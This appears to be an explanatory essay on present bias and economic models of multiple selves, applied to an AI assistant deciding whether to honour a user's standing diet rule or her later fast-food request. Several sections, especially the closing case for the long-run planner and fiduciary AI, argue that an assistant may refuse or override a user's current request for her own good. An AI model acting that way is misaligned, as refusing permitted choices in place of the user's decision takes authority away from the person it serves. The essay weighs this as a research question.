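# Which self should an AI assistant serve? Present bias and models of multiple selves

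## Why one user can give an assistant conflicting instructions

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, beyond any steady discounting of the future. Economists and psychologists use it to explain why people exercise less, save less and put off more work than they plan to. It matters for the design of AI assistants because an assistant that works for someone over months hears from them both when they are planning and when it is time to act.

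*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user called Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Her first message is a standing instruction, one given in advance to govern how the assistant treats later requests, and her second is the kind of request she wanted it to refuse. Always following the latest instruction would make the standing instruction useless, but always following the earliest would prevent an adult from choosing what she eats.

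Carroll and colleagues describe a choice between Alice's original preference and the autonomy of "current Alice". They argue that existing alignment methods mostly ignore this choice because those methods represent what a person wants with a single reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that never changes. The assistant can also influence what Alice comes to want. If it aimed only at her eventual satisfaction, it might soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly and was truly content.

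### How a plan comes undone

Alice's two messages are hard to explain under the model that economists used for most of the twentieth century. That model, exponential discounting, was developed by Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937. It shrinks the value of a benefit by the same factor, delta (δ), for each period of delay, so a benefit t periods away counts for δ^t of its full value. Waiting one extra day therefore reduces its value by the same proportion whether that day is tomorrow or a year off, and two options a fixed time apart keep their ranking as they approach. A person who prefers a plan in January will still prefer it in June, unless something else has changed.

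Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered people who discount at some other, uneven rate. If such a person makes a plan and is free to reconsider it, Strotz asked, "will he abide by it or disobey it?" Often the person will disobey. Psychologists then supplied a specific uneven rate. As O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, recount, researchers working with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed hyperbolic discounting to describe how animals respond to delay, and later work, much of it by George Ainslie, extended the idea to people. The usual formula is

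V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steeply the person discounts. Take k = 1 per day and a choice between 50 units of enjoyment now and 90 units a day later. The 50 is worth 50/(1 + 0) = 50 and the 90 is worth 90/(1 + 1) = 45, so the person takes the 50. Ten days ahead, the same two rewards are worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and 90/12 = 7.5, so the person plans to wait for the 90. This is a preference reversal: choosing the larger, later reward from a distance and the smaller, sooner one when it is at hand. With these numbers the switch comes six hours before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth 40. An exponential discounter who halved the value of everything with each day's delay would also take 50 over 45 today, but would have ranked them the same way ten days earlier, at 0.049 against 0.044.

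The units here have to be enjoyment (utility, in economists' language) and not dollars, because someone who can borrow and lend freely should take whichever sum is worth more at the going interest rate, however impatient they are. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995) reports laboratory results in which 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both got shorter.

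Economists mostly prefer a simpler version, the beta-delta model. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and David Laibson's work in the 1990s made it the standard way to describe a single person. Seen from the present, total utility is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one period later, and so on. Delta works as before. Beta (β), which is below 1 for a present-biased person, marks down everything that is not now, once, by the same amount. Setting beta to 1 brings back exponential discounting. In typical estimates, according to Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, beta is well below 1 and delta is close to 1, which puts nearly all the discounting between now and the next period.

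Laibson's (2014) lecture slides, *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, give an example with beta = 0.5 and delta = 1. Exercise imposes a burden of 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 8 the next day. The day before, the burden and the benefit are both in the future, so beta halves them both. Exercise is then worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1, and the person plans to do it. When the day comes, beta halves only the benefit, so exercise is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, and the person stays at home. Exercising tomorrow still looks worth +1, so the person makes the same plan again. The same reversal occurs with any activity whose delayed benefit is greater than its immediate burden, but whose benefit multiplied by beta is not.

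In Alice's case the order is reversed, and the pleasure comes before the harm. Laibson's slides also give an example of this, in which candy brings 2 units of pleasure immediately and 3 units of harm later. The candy is worth 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5 to someone planning in advance, but 2 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 to someone who can eat it now. If fast food is like this for Alice, both of her messages follow from the same weights, and the only change between them is how soon dinner is, not her tastes or knowledge.

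The hyperbolic and beta-delta models differ on when the change happens. On a hyperbolic curve, the pull of the sooner reward grows gradually, while in the beta-delta model it jumps once the reward counts as part of "now". O'Donoghue and Rabin think the beta-delta version is closer to the psychology, though they concede that little evidence compares the two directly. Ericson and Laibson list the length of "now" as an open question in the field. An assistant would need at least a rough answer to judge whether a lunch order that Alice places at breakfast follows a plan or gives in to temptation.

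### Whether people see it coming

Researchers usually model a present-biased person as a series of separate agents, each controlling only what happens in its own period. Other models divide the person into a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer" who exist at the same time. In either kind of model, the Alice who wrote the standing instruction is the planner, who weighs all periods from a distance, and the Alice who wants a burger is the momentary chooser.

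What the planner does depends on how she expects the chooser to behave. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) distinguish naive people, who believe their future selves will share their present preferences, from sophisticated people, who know exactly how present-biased those selves will be. Most people probably fall between these extremes, and economists model them as believing that their beta lies between its true value and 1. In Laibson's exercise example, neither the naive nor the sophisticated person goes to the gym, but only the naive person pays for a membership.

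Only someone with a degree of sophistication has a reason to want a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises their own later choices. Alice's standing instruction looks like one, because she anticipates her later requests and tells the assistant to refuse them. A vaguer instruction ("help me eat healthily") would be weaker evidence of sophistication. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) warn against reading too much into such behaviour. People who keep buying snacks in small packages may be rationing themselves, or they may wrongly expect each time that they won't want many. A naive Alice could likewise write a vague instruction as a forecast of what she will want, without meaning it to bind her.

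Foresight can also backfire. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe a person who counts future rewards at half their value (beta = 0.5) and has a coupon for one film over four Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A naive person plans to wait for the best film, which counts as 6.5 until the last week. They skip the films worth 3 and 5 but see the third, because 8 is more than 6.5. A sophisticated person foresees giving in that week. In the second week, they would therefore be choosing between a film worth 5 now and the film worth 8 later, which counts as 4, so they would give in then too. In the first week, they are therefore choosing between a film worth 3 now and the film worth 5 later, which counts as 2.5, so they see the worst film of the four. Foresight helps with unpleasant tasks because people see the real consequences of delay, but with pleasures such as food it can lead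 them to conclude that holding out is pointless.

### Other reasons for the same request

So far we have assumed that Alice is present-biased. But her assistant has only an old instruction and a new request, and present bias is only one of several possible explanations for them.

Alice may have changed her instructions because she learned something new. Ericson and Laibson define consistency in terms of plans that allow for different circumstances. Someone who planned to run but stays in with a twisted ankle is still consistent, because she would have made the same choice if asked in advance about a twisted ankle. Similarly, Alice's doctor may have lifted the diet, or the burger place may be the only restaurant open at midnight.

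The way people's choices change is evidence about whether their tastes merely fluctuate, though it doesn't settle the question. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, argues that if tastes merely fluctuated, people should switch in both directions, but in many experiments they switch mostly in one. In one experiment, 60% of thirsty subjects chose juice now over twice as much juice in five minutes, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by another twenty minutes.

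One-way switching is weaker evidence of present bias than it looks. In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did so on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, reproduce those figures with hypothetical people who have no present bias. On the day, each person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units, and an 80% chance of feeling normal, in which case the unhealthy one is better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one's expected advantage is negative (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). They should then switch if they find that they feel normal. If 38% of people are in that position and the rest already know how they will feel, about half choose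 healthy in advance, a fifth do on the day, and every switch is towards the unhealthy snack. Alice may similarly have set her rule as insurance against an occasional bad week, and now know that this week isn't one.

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under a common assumption about preferences, choices revised in this way rule out a consistent person only if the later ranking of some pair of options always reverses the earlier one. So if Alice keeps to her diet on some evenings and not on others, a log of her requests is not enough to establish that she is present-biased. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) reports a compatible experimental result. At least half of the subjects were consistent over time, and about half of the rest had stationary preferences, meaning that delaying two rewards equally did not change how they ranked them. Present bias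 would have changed that ranking when the sooner reward was immediate, so something else probably changed their minds.

Alice may also have changed her values for good. After three months of salads, she may have decided that she would rather enjoy her food and accept the risk. Under the beta-delta model, the assistant can look for this by asking what she wants next week. If she is present-biased, she wants the burger tonight and the rule back tomorrow, because the momentary chooser agrees with the planner about every day except today. If her values have changed, she wants the rule gone. The test is far from perfect, because she will also want the rule back if she has learned something that applies only to tonight, and hunger may distort what she says about next week, a mistake known as projection bias.

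Impatience alone would not explain Alice's conflicting instructions. If she discounted the future heavily but at a steady rate, she might well order the burger, but she would also have planned to order it and would have had no reason to ask for refusals. A calculation in O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2015 article shows that steady discounting can account for little of everyday impatience. Caring 1% less about tomorrow than about today, compounded over a year, gives 0.99^365, or about 0.026, so such a person would care roughly forty times as much about now as about a year from now, which nobody does. But the assistant may see only a single order with no standing instruction, and then it cannot distinguish steady impatience, present bias and a simple liking for burgers.

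### Four possible answers

Suppose the assistant asks, and the user replies that they want a burger tonight and the rule back tomorrow, and that they have had no news from the doctor. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to hold. They compared eight ways of choosing what the assistant should aim for in such situations. Each either risked encouraging the assistant to influence the user in undesirable ways or was so cautious that it favoured doing nothing in many settings.

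One answer is to serve the planner. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend judging a present-biased person's welfare by the long-run criterion, as if beta were 1. By that measure the burger is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the assistant should refuse. Another answer is to serve the chooser. Alice is the one who is hungry, and it is her body and her money. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused" because "bias" prejudges her choice as a mistake. A more sceptical answer is that neither message reveals what Alice truly wants, since there may be no consistent inner person, and that the assistant needs some other basis for deciding. The last answer is to let Alice decide. When she first writes the rule, the assistant asks whether it should hold against her later objections, for how long, and what she would have to do to cancel it.

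## Models of a person as several selves

To serve Alice's planner or her momentary chooser, an assistant would need an account of what these are and how they coexist in one person. Economists and psychologists have offered several, but they disagree about whether the planner should be in charge, and even about whether she exists, so the assistant's job is different under each account.

### A planner and many doers

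*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) presents the planner-doer model, which treats a person as an organisation with one far-sighted manager and a series of short-sighted employees. Shefrin (2025) calls it the first formal economic model to give an individual two decision-making systems.

Shefrin and Thaler (1978) had explained their reasons in an earlier draft with the same title, which begins with a gap in Strotz's account of broken plans. Strotz thought it rational for people to restrict their own later choices if they know their preferences will change. But suppose a man prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. If he shops at three, he has no reason to buy fish unless he thinks the afternoon preference is the right one. By contrast, someone who always orders too much in restaurants, because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good, recognises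 the large order as a mistake, so it makes sense for him to phone in a smaller one at three.

The model captures that recognition by putting both points of view inside the person at once. Each period has its own doer, who controls that period's spending and cares only about that period. A single planner spends nothing herself but cares how satisfied all the doers are. The doer in period t gets satisfaction Z_t(c_t) from consuming c_t, and always wants more. The planner wants to maximise V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), while total spending cannot exceed lifetime income. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Thaler's Nobel prize, describes the contrast as one between current utility and lifetime utility. Suppose someone earns 10 a month for three months and can borrow freely. The first doer would borrow against the later months' income and spend all 30 at once. The planner might prefer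 to spend 10 a month, but she doesn't control the spending.

The planner can impose a rule that limits what the doers can do, such as a ban on borrowing, or she can change what they want, for example through guilt, which Shefrin and Thaler represent with a parameter θ (theta). The higher θ is, the less the doer enjoys any given amount of spending and the sooner the doer stops. Guilt leaves the doer free to choose but reduces the pleasure of spending, so the planner increases it only until the loss to the present doer matches the gain to later ones. A rule that someone else enforces needs no guilt, but nobody can list every legitimate exception in advance.

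Shefrin and Thaler compare this to a bank. An owner who handles loan applications personally uses both a credit-scoring program and an interview, because the interview reveals things the score misses. If the owner then hires an equally skilled employee, the owner may do better to drop the interviews, since the employee doesn't keep the profits and may get careless. Or the owner can let the program decide the clear cases and the employee decide only those near the cut-off. An AI assistant could act as the scoring program for Alice, rejecting fried chicken, approving salads and leaving her to decide on a sandwich.

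In this model, the assistant is a tool for the planner, and a better one than the planner had before. Shefrin and Thaler recommend simple, stable rules with few or no exceptions, because a doer who has to judge whether a rule applies may well decide that it doesn't. An assistant that applied the rule itself could handle more exceptions, including illness, birthdays and restaurants open at midnight. But it would still depend on Alice for most of the facts, and at dinner time the doer would be supplying them.

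### Self-control at a price

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) also describes a long-run self and a series of short-run selves, but in this model they all enjoy the same things. The short-run selves ignore the future, while the long-run self wants tonight's dinner to taste good and also wants to be healthy next year.

In each period, the long-run self can reshape the short-run self's desires, at a cost, before the short-run self acts. In the simplest version of the model,

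cost of self-control = γ × (short-run utility of the most tempting option − short-run utility of the option chosen)

where γ (gamma) measures how hard the person finds it to resist. Suppose she can have one unit of enjoyment now or two in the next period, and doesn't discount the future at all. Taking the unit now is worth 1. Waiting is worth 2 − γ, so she waits only if γ is below 1. If both rewards move back by one period, the short-run self has nothing at stake and resistance costs nothing, so she chooses the two units however high γ is. The result is the same preference reversal that the beta-delta model produces.

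How much self-control a person needs depends on where she makes a decision, which Fudenberg and Levine illustrate with a bank and a nightclub. At the bank there is nothing to buy, so withdrawing a sensible amount of cash takes no self-control. At the nightclub she spends all of it. If she unexpectedly wins a small sum there, she spends that too, but she would save most of the same sum if it appeared in her bank account. In their basic savings model, a person who always has access to all her wealth saves a fraction δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of it each period, while one who decides at the bank saves δ. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 1, these fractions are 82% and 90%.

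An assistant could help Alice commit to a meal in advance, much as people can use a bank to limit their spending. After breakfast it could ask what she wants for dinner, place the order and have it delivered at seven, so that one self wouldn't have to refuse another at dinnertime.

An assistant might also help Alice keep to her diet by taking on tasks that have nothing to do with food. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, who asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit. When the real desserts were in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. With photographs the figures were 45% and 42%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Fudenberg and Levine take this as evidence that self-control draws on limited mental resources and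 gets harder as other demands use them up. If so, an assistant that dealt with Alice's expense claims on a bad day could make it easier for her to choose the salad, even if it didn't know she was on a diet.

The model has trouble with short delays. In a later paper, *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) concede that it implausibly treats decisions made at the same moment differently from decisions made a tiny interval apart. They revised the model to include short-run selves who live for more than one period. The length of "now" is a problem in both this model and the beta-delta model.

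### Selves as opponents

Thomas Schelling came to the subject from studying threats and promises between adversaries. In a 1978 article, "Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management", he described the person who starts a diet and the person who breaks it as two players, the straight self and the wayward self, who take turns being in charge. The names seem to favour the straight self, but his analysis of their tactics does not require either to be the real person. Shefrin and Thaler thought his model very similar to theirs. One difference is that their planner has a claim to authority, because she takes every doer's satisfaction into account, whereas Schelling's two selves are closer to equals.

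The straight self moves first. She can keep no biscuits in the house, or impose a waiting period before any order. She can adopt a rule such as "no dessert" rather than "less dessert", because breaking a "no dessert" rule is obvious. She can also offer the wayward self a deal, such as burgers on Saturdays only. But the wayward self moves last and can go out to the shop.

Either self can recruit the assistant as a third party in this contest, an idea that the MIT researcher Michael Schrage has since applied to AI agents. In the other models the assistant's difficulty is incomplete information, but in Schelling's, Alice may tell it things in order to manipulate it. If she knows that it will lift the ban when her doctor does, she would type "my doctor says it's fine" on a bad evening whether or not it was true. She also has a reason to exaggerate when she writes the rule, perhaps by inventing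 a medical condition, so that the assistant will take the rule more seriously later.

The assistant also cannot stay neutral by always following the latest message, because the wayward self sends that message and would get her way.

### Choices as precedents

The psychiatrist George Ainslie leaves the planner out of his model. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) describe a person as a marketplace of competing interests, each of which wins when its reward looks biggest. They ask how an inner executive too weak to resist a temptation could be strong enough to impose a principle on the person. Even a preference for limiting one's own later choices doesn't require such an executive. Some pigeons that reliably take a small amount of food now over a larger amount later will peck a key beforehand that removes the smaller option.

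Ainslie and Monterosso derive willpower from the shape of the hyperbolic curve. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, so distant rewards keep more of their value than they would under exponential discounting. This matters when a person settles a whole series of choices at once, which is known as bundling. Take the earlier choice between 50 units of enjoyment now and 90 a day later, with k = 1, and suppose that it comes up again every ten days. On its own, today's choice favours the sooner reward, by 50 to 45. But if today's decision settles four such choices, their values are

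sooner: 50/1 + 50/11 + 50/21 + 50/31 = 58.5

later: 90/2 + 90/12 + 90/22 + 90/32 = 59.4

and the later rewards win. Waiting loses 5 units on today's choice but gains about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 on the other three, because from today's distance the person already prefers the 90 in each of them. With only three choices in the bundle, the sooner rewards would still have won, by 56.9 to 56.6.

Exponential discounting rules this out. If each day's delay multiplies value by d, a choice t days from now is between rewards worth 50dᵗ and 90dᵗ⁺¹ today, and the difference is dᵗ(90d − 50). Since dᵗ is always positive, the sign depends only on 90d − 50, which is the same for every choice in the series. Someone who prefers the 50 today (because d is below 5/9) therefore prefers it on every later occasion too, and adding up a hundred such choices can't reverse the preference. The beta-delta model allows a reversal,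 and with fewer choices than under the hyperbola. With beta at 0.5 and delta at 1, two choices are enough, since the sooner rewards are worth 75 in total and the later ones 90.

In ordinary life, the choice at tonight's dinner does not determine the choices at the next three. Today's self would most like to take the 50 now and have later selves wait. The table shows what all four choices together are worth to her, depending on what she does today and on the other three occasions.

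| | She waits on later occasions | She takes the 50 on later occasions |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes the 50 today** | 64.4 | 58.5 |
| **She waits today** | 59.4 | 53.5 |

Taking the 50 today is better by 5 whichever column she is in. But if she takes it every time, she ends up with 58.5, whereas waiting every time would have been worth 59.4. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if neither did. Ainslie and Monterosso see successive selves as players in a repeated version of it. A future self can't punish a past one, but today's self can stop trusting later selves to wait, because what she does tonight is her best evidence of what she will do on similar evenings. If she regards tonight as a test case, only the top right and bottom left of the table are open to her, and she waits. A personal rule, such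 as "no fast food on weeknights", defines which evenings count as test cases.

Experiments support the first half of this theory better than the second. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards, either once a week for five weeks or once for all five weeks. The students chose the later rewards more often when they made a single decision, for both money and food. Ainslie and Monterosso found a similar effect in all eight rats they tested with sugar water. A personal rule is weaker than these arrangements because only the person's own expectations tie the choices together. In the closest test of such a rule, Kirby and Guastello merely suggested to students that their present choices might predict their future ones. This also made them more patient, but by less. Ainslie and Monterosso think the full process, in which people keep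 revising their predictions about themselves, is probably impossible to study in a controlled experiment.

An assistant can therefore act as a witness. When Alice asks for a burger on a Thursday, it could mention before placing the order that this would be her first weeknight exception in six weeks, and ask what makes tonight different. It could also remember how she originally worded the rule, which would make it harder for her to count Thursday as part of the weekend. Shefrin and Thaler observe that keeping track of an unwanted activity often seems to reduce it. But precedents can also give her a reason to break the rule. If the assistant truthfully reports that she has broken it on four of the last five Thursdays, she has good reason to think she is in the right-hand column of the table, where holding out tonight has the lowest number in the table.

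### One self and a menu

Alice might want protection from burgers even if she has only one self. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who decides in the morning which restaurant to visit and at lunchtime what to eat there. Her preferences don't change in between. What she has preferences about, though, is the menu as well as the meal, because an option can bother her even if she never chooses it. The value of a menu A is

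U(A) = max[u + v] − max v

where each maximum covers everything on the menu. Here u is an option's commitment utility, meaning its worth to her if it were the only thing available, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunch she chooses whatever has the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she chooses.

Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2. If both are on the menu, u + v is 5 for the salad and 4 for the burger, so she eats the salad. Subtracting the largest v gives the menu a value of 5 − 2 = 3. A menu with only salad has a value of 5, and one with only a burger has a value of 2. Adding the burger to the salad therefore lowers the menu's value by 2, even though she doesn't eat it. If the burger's v were 4, its u + v would be 6, so she would eat it instead of the salad. The menu's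 value would then be 6 − 4 = 2, the same as if it had only the burger.

The assistant can therefore leave the burger restaurant out of its suggestions, which saves Alice the effort of resisting without overruling her. It would have to be thorough, because in this model only the most tempting option on a menu lowers its value. If fries are added to the example, with u = 1 and v = 1.5, the value of the menu stays at 3. Removing only the fries would achieve nothing, and removing only the burger would raise the value to just 3.5. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may not work this way, since a long list of tempting dishes could be harder to resist than a short one.

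Fudenberg and Levine discuss an example from Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini, in which a person who chooses broccoli over frozen yogurt may switch to the yogurt once ice cream is also available. Turning down ice cream for broccoli is too much of a strain, and yogurt is a compromise. This switch can't happen in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where an unchosen dish affects how the person feels but not what she eats. It can happen in Fudenberg and Levine's if the strain of self-control rises more than in proportion to the temptation. An assistant that lists ice cream for completeness might then change Alice's order, even if she never orders ice cream.

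Fudenberg and Levine show that when the cost does rise in proportion, their model satisfies all of Gul and Pesendorfer's assumptions. A long-run self who restrains a short-run self then makes the same choices as a single person who dislikes temptation. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) add that in finite settings their model can also reproduce the behaviour that economists had explained by time-inconsistent preferences. So an assistant couldn't tell from Alice's orders alone how many selves she has.

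### Whether an enforcer weakens willpower

Some of the models do lead to different advice in practice. Suppose that Alice would resist the burger if she saw it, and eat her salad. If she is a sophisticated person in the beta-delta model, she gains nothing when the assistant hides the burger, because she knows that she won't order it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example she gains 2 units, and in Fudenberg and Levine's model she avoids the effort of self-control. In the planner-doer model she can eat her lunch without the guilt that was stopping her from ordering the burger. On Ainslie's account she might lose something, because each burger she turns down is a precedent, and hiding this one prevents her from setting another.

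A thought experiment from Ainslie and Monterosso sharpens the worry. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, refusing today's cigarette seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She smokes it in both cases. Fixing her future choices puts her in one column of the table above, and the sooner reward is better by 5 in either column, so only uncertainty about her future gives her a reason to hold out.

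An assistant that reliably enforces a diet from tomorrow resembles the second angel, though Ainslie and Monterosso were not writing about AI assistants. The user who wants a burger tonight and the rule back tomorrow is asking for this. If the assistant agrees, tonight's burger no longer threatens the diet, so she has no reason to refuse it, and if she can make the same request tomorrow, she will have no reason to refuse that burger either. Enforcing the rule tonight as well would prevent this, but then she would learn nothing from eating a salad about what she would have done on her own. Ainslie and Monterosso accordingly describe commitment as removing the need for willpower, not as a form of it. If Alice's confidence in her own rules depends on having kept them, she might find it harder to resist a cake at the office, where the assistant can't enforce the diet, or to keep to the diet at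 all if she stops using the assistant.

The pension studies that Shefrin and Thaler review offer some indirect evidence on the other side. A compulsory pension forces people to save, so if outside enforcement undermined self-discipline, people with pensions should save less of the money they still control. Philip Cagan found the opposite in survey data on members of Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation. Households with a pension put 2.8% of their income into discretionary saving, compared with 2.3% for households without one, and they also saved more through other contracts, such as insurance. Cagan thought that joining a plan made people more aware of what they would need in retirement. Alicia Munnell reanalysed the data with a different measure of saving and found no significant effect. A later study by Munnell found that pensions did displace other saving, though Shefrin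 and Thaler considered its data too limited to rely on. None of this is strong evidence, since people who like saving may look for jobs with pensions, and putting money aside once a month is not much like facing a menu every evening. Still, in the first two analyses, compulsory pensions don't seem to have weakened people's habit of saving on their own.

An assistant could also hedge by enforcing only part of the rule. It might block deliveries after ten at night, when Alice nearly always gives in, but let her choose her own lunch and record the days when she picks the salad.

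## The case for serving the long-run planner

If an assistant blocks Alice's late-night orders, it follows her plan instead of her request, and its designers need a reason for that. The usual reason comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin, who proposed in 1999 that economists judge a present-biased person's behaviour by how she would now want to behave in future if she were fully informed. In the beta-delta model, this long-run criterion means setting beta to 1.

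### One dissenting day

Suppose the exercise session in Laibson's example, which takes an effort of 6 and brings a benefit of 8 a day later, falls on a Thursday. With beta at 0.5, the person values it at +1 from Monday to Wednesday and at −2 on Thursday. On Friday the effort is over and she enjoys the benefit. Only her Thursday self would rather skip the session. By the long-run criterion, it is worth −6 + 8 = +2. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, describe the preference for immediate gratification as one that people "disagree with at every other moment of their lives".

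Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, apply the same argument to weeks and credit it to a 2006 paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin. Each week's self wants to give less weight to everything that comes later, but the many earlier selves wanted more equal weights, so it is reasonable to side with them.

The earlier selves' impartiality is a better argument for the planner than their number. A head count alone is not very convincing, because anyone can enlarge the majority by cutting the week into hours. Neither the burden nor the benefit is immediate for the earlier selves, so they compare the two on equal terms. Thursday's self doesn't, although she agrees with the others about every other day.

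Economists have no agreed criterion for such cases, and early work used a stricter test, under which a change is an improvement only if every self prefers it. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that this test and the long-run criterion often lead to the same conclusion, and they expect economists to settle on the long-run criterion as the best single one. The exercise example shows how the two can agree. If the person exercises every day from Thursday to Sunday, Thursday's self values the whole programme at −6 + 0.5 × (8 − 6 + 8 − 6 + 8 − 6 + 8) = +1. She would rather start on Friday, but she prefers the programme to no exercise. The later selves prefer it too, since each starts the day with the benefit of the previous session.

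The long-run planner approves of some indulgences. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2005 article, a bag of potato chips gives immediate pleasure v, costs p and does future harm c. A person should buy it when v is greater than c + p, but actually buys it when v is greater than β(c + p). If c is 2, p is 1 and β is 0.5, she should buy chips worth more than 3 to her, but she buys chips worth more than 1.5. The planner objects only to the bags between those two values, and she wants her later self to have a bag worth 4.

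Giving the momentary chooser what she asks for may not even be good for her. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model of the credit market, lenders offer loans that are cheap if the borrower repays quickly and carry a large penalty if she doesn't. A borrower who underestimates her present bias expects to repay quickly, so she thinks the loan is cheap and borrows too much. When the first payment comes due, she chooses to delay and pays the penalty. The self who delays gets her way, but she would have been better off if she had foreseen the delay and borrowed less. Competition between lenders doesn't help, because the borrower picks the loan that looks best to her at the start.

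### What behaviour doesn't reveal

Even an AI company that only wanted to help its users could end up serving the chooser by accident. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces the problem with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

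Their model replaces the bowl with a feed of posts or videos. After each item, the user's impulsive side ("system 1") reacts first. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side ("system 2") decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v̄ to it on average, but also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough it would like to leave, but it has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. So

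expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time while system 2 is interested and the second covers the time after that. System 2 can foresee all this, and if the expected benefit is negative the user never opens the feed. With v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance that an item appeals to system 1 (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
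|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The platform in this model wants to maximise the user's benefit, but it can only see how long people stay. If it makes the feed more compulsive, raising p from 0 to 0.5, sessions go from five items to six and the benefit falls from 5 to 4. If it instead leaves p at 0 and finds content that holds system 2's interest for six items, sessions lengthen by the same amount, but the benefit rises to 6. The platform's data look the same in both cases. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive because sessions are getting longer, it ends up at p = 5/6, where sessions are longest and the user gets no benefit from them. If p rises slightly further, the user quits.

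Removing everything tempting is also a mistake, because compulsive content may be more enjoyable. If v̄ increases with p according to v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero near p = 0.9.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones from the outset, so their work is not independent evidence for the planner. But their point about inference applies to anyone who cares about system 2 at all. They add that good intentions don't solve the problem, because a browser plug-in that rearranged the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it based its choices only on her activity.

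By analogy, an assistant would do the same if its developers trained it on how much people use it, or on the ratings they give straight after a reply. Alice gives a high rating when her burger is on its way and a low one when the assistant refuses. The momentary chooser always does the rating, so this training would tend to teach the assistant to ignore standing instructions. The analogy is imperfect because a feed moves on by itself, whereas Alice has to type a request, which gives her reflective side more of a chance to intervene. Her assistant also has her own account of what she wants, which the platform lacks. Developers could ask for ratings a week later, or ask users beforehand which requests they would want the assistant to question.

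### A more patient adviser

The law already requires some agents, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, to look beyond a client's instructions. These fiduciaries must act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) work out how to design AI systems for organisations with such duties. Loyalty can mean obeying the client's instructions or using one's own judgement to serve the client's best interests. Benthall and Shekman prefer the second meaning for AI, because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete and the system's design can influence which instructions people give. They advise against training such a system directly on users' behaviour or ratings. They also suggest that a court might find a social media company negligent for treating engagement as a sign of what users wanted.

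Software that infers a person's goals from her behaviour has to assume or estimate how heavily she discounts the future. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary adviser might usefully correct inconsistencies in that discounting. The adviser would infer what a person finds rewarding by assuming one level of patience, then recommend what would best serve those same rewards if she were more patient. For Alice's burger, it would keep her 2 units of pleasure and 3 of harm but set beta to 1, so it would recommend against ordering. It wouldn't need its own opinion about how good burgers are or how much health matters.

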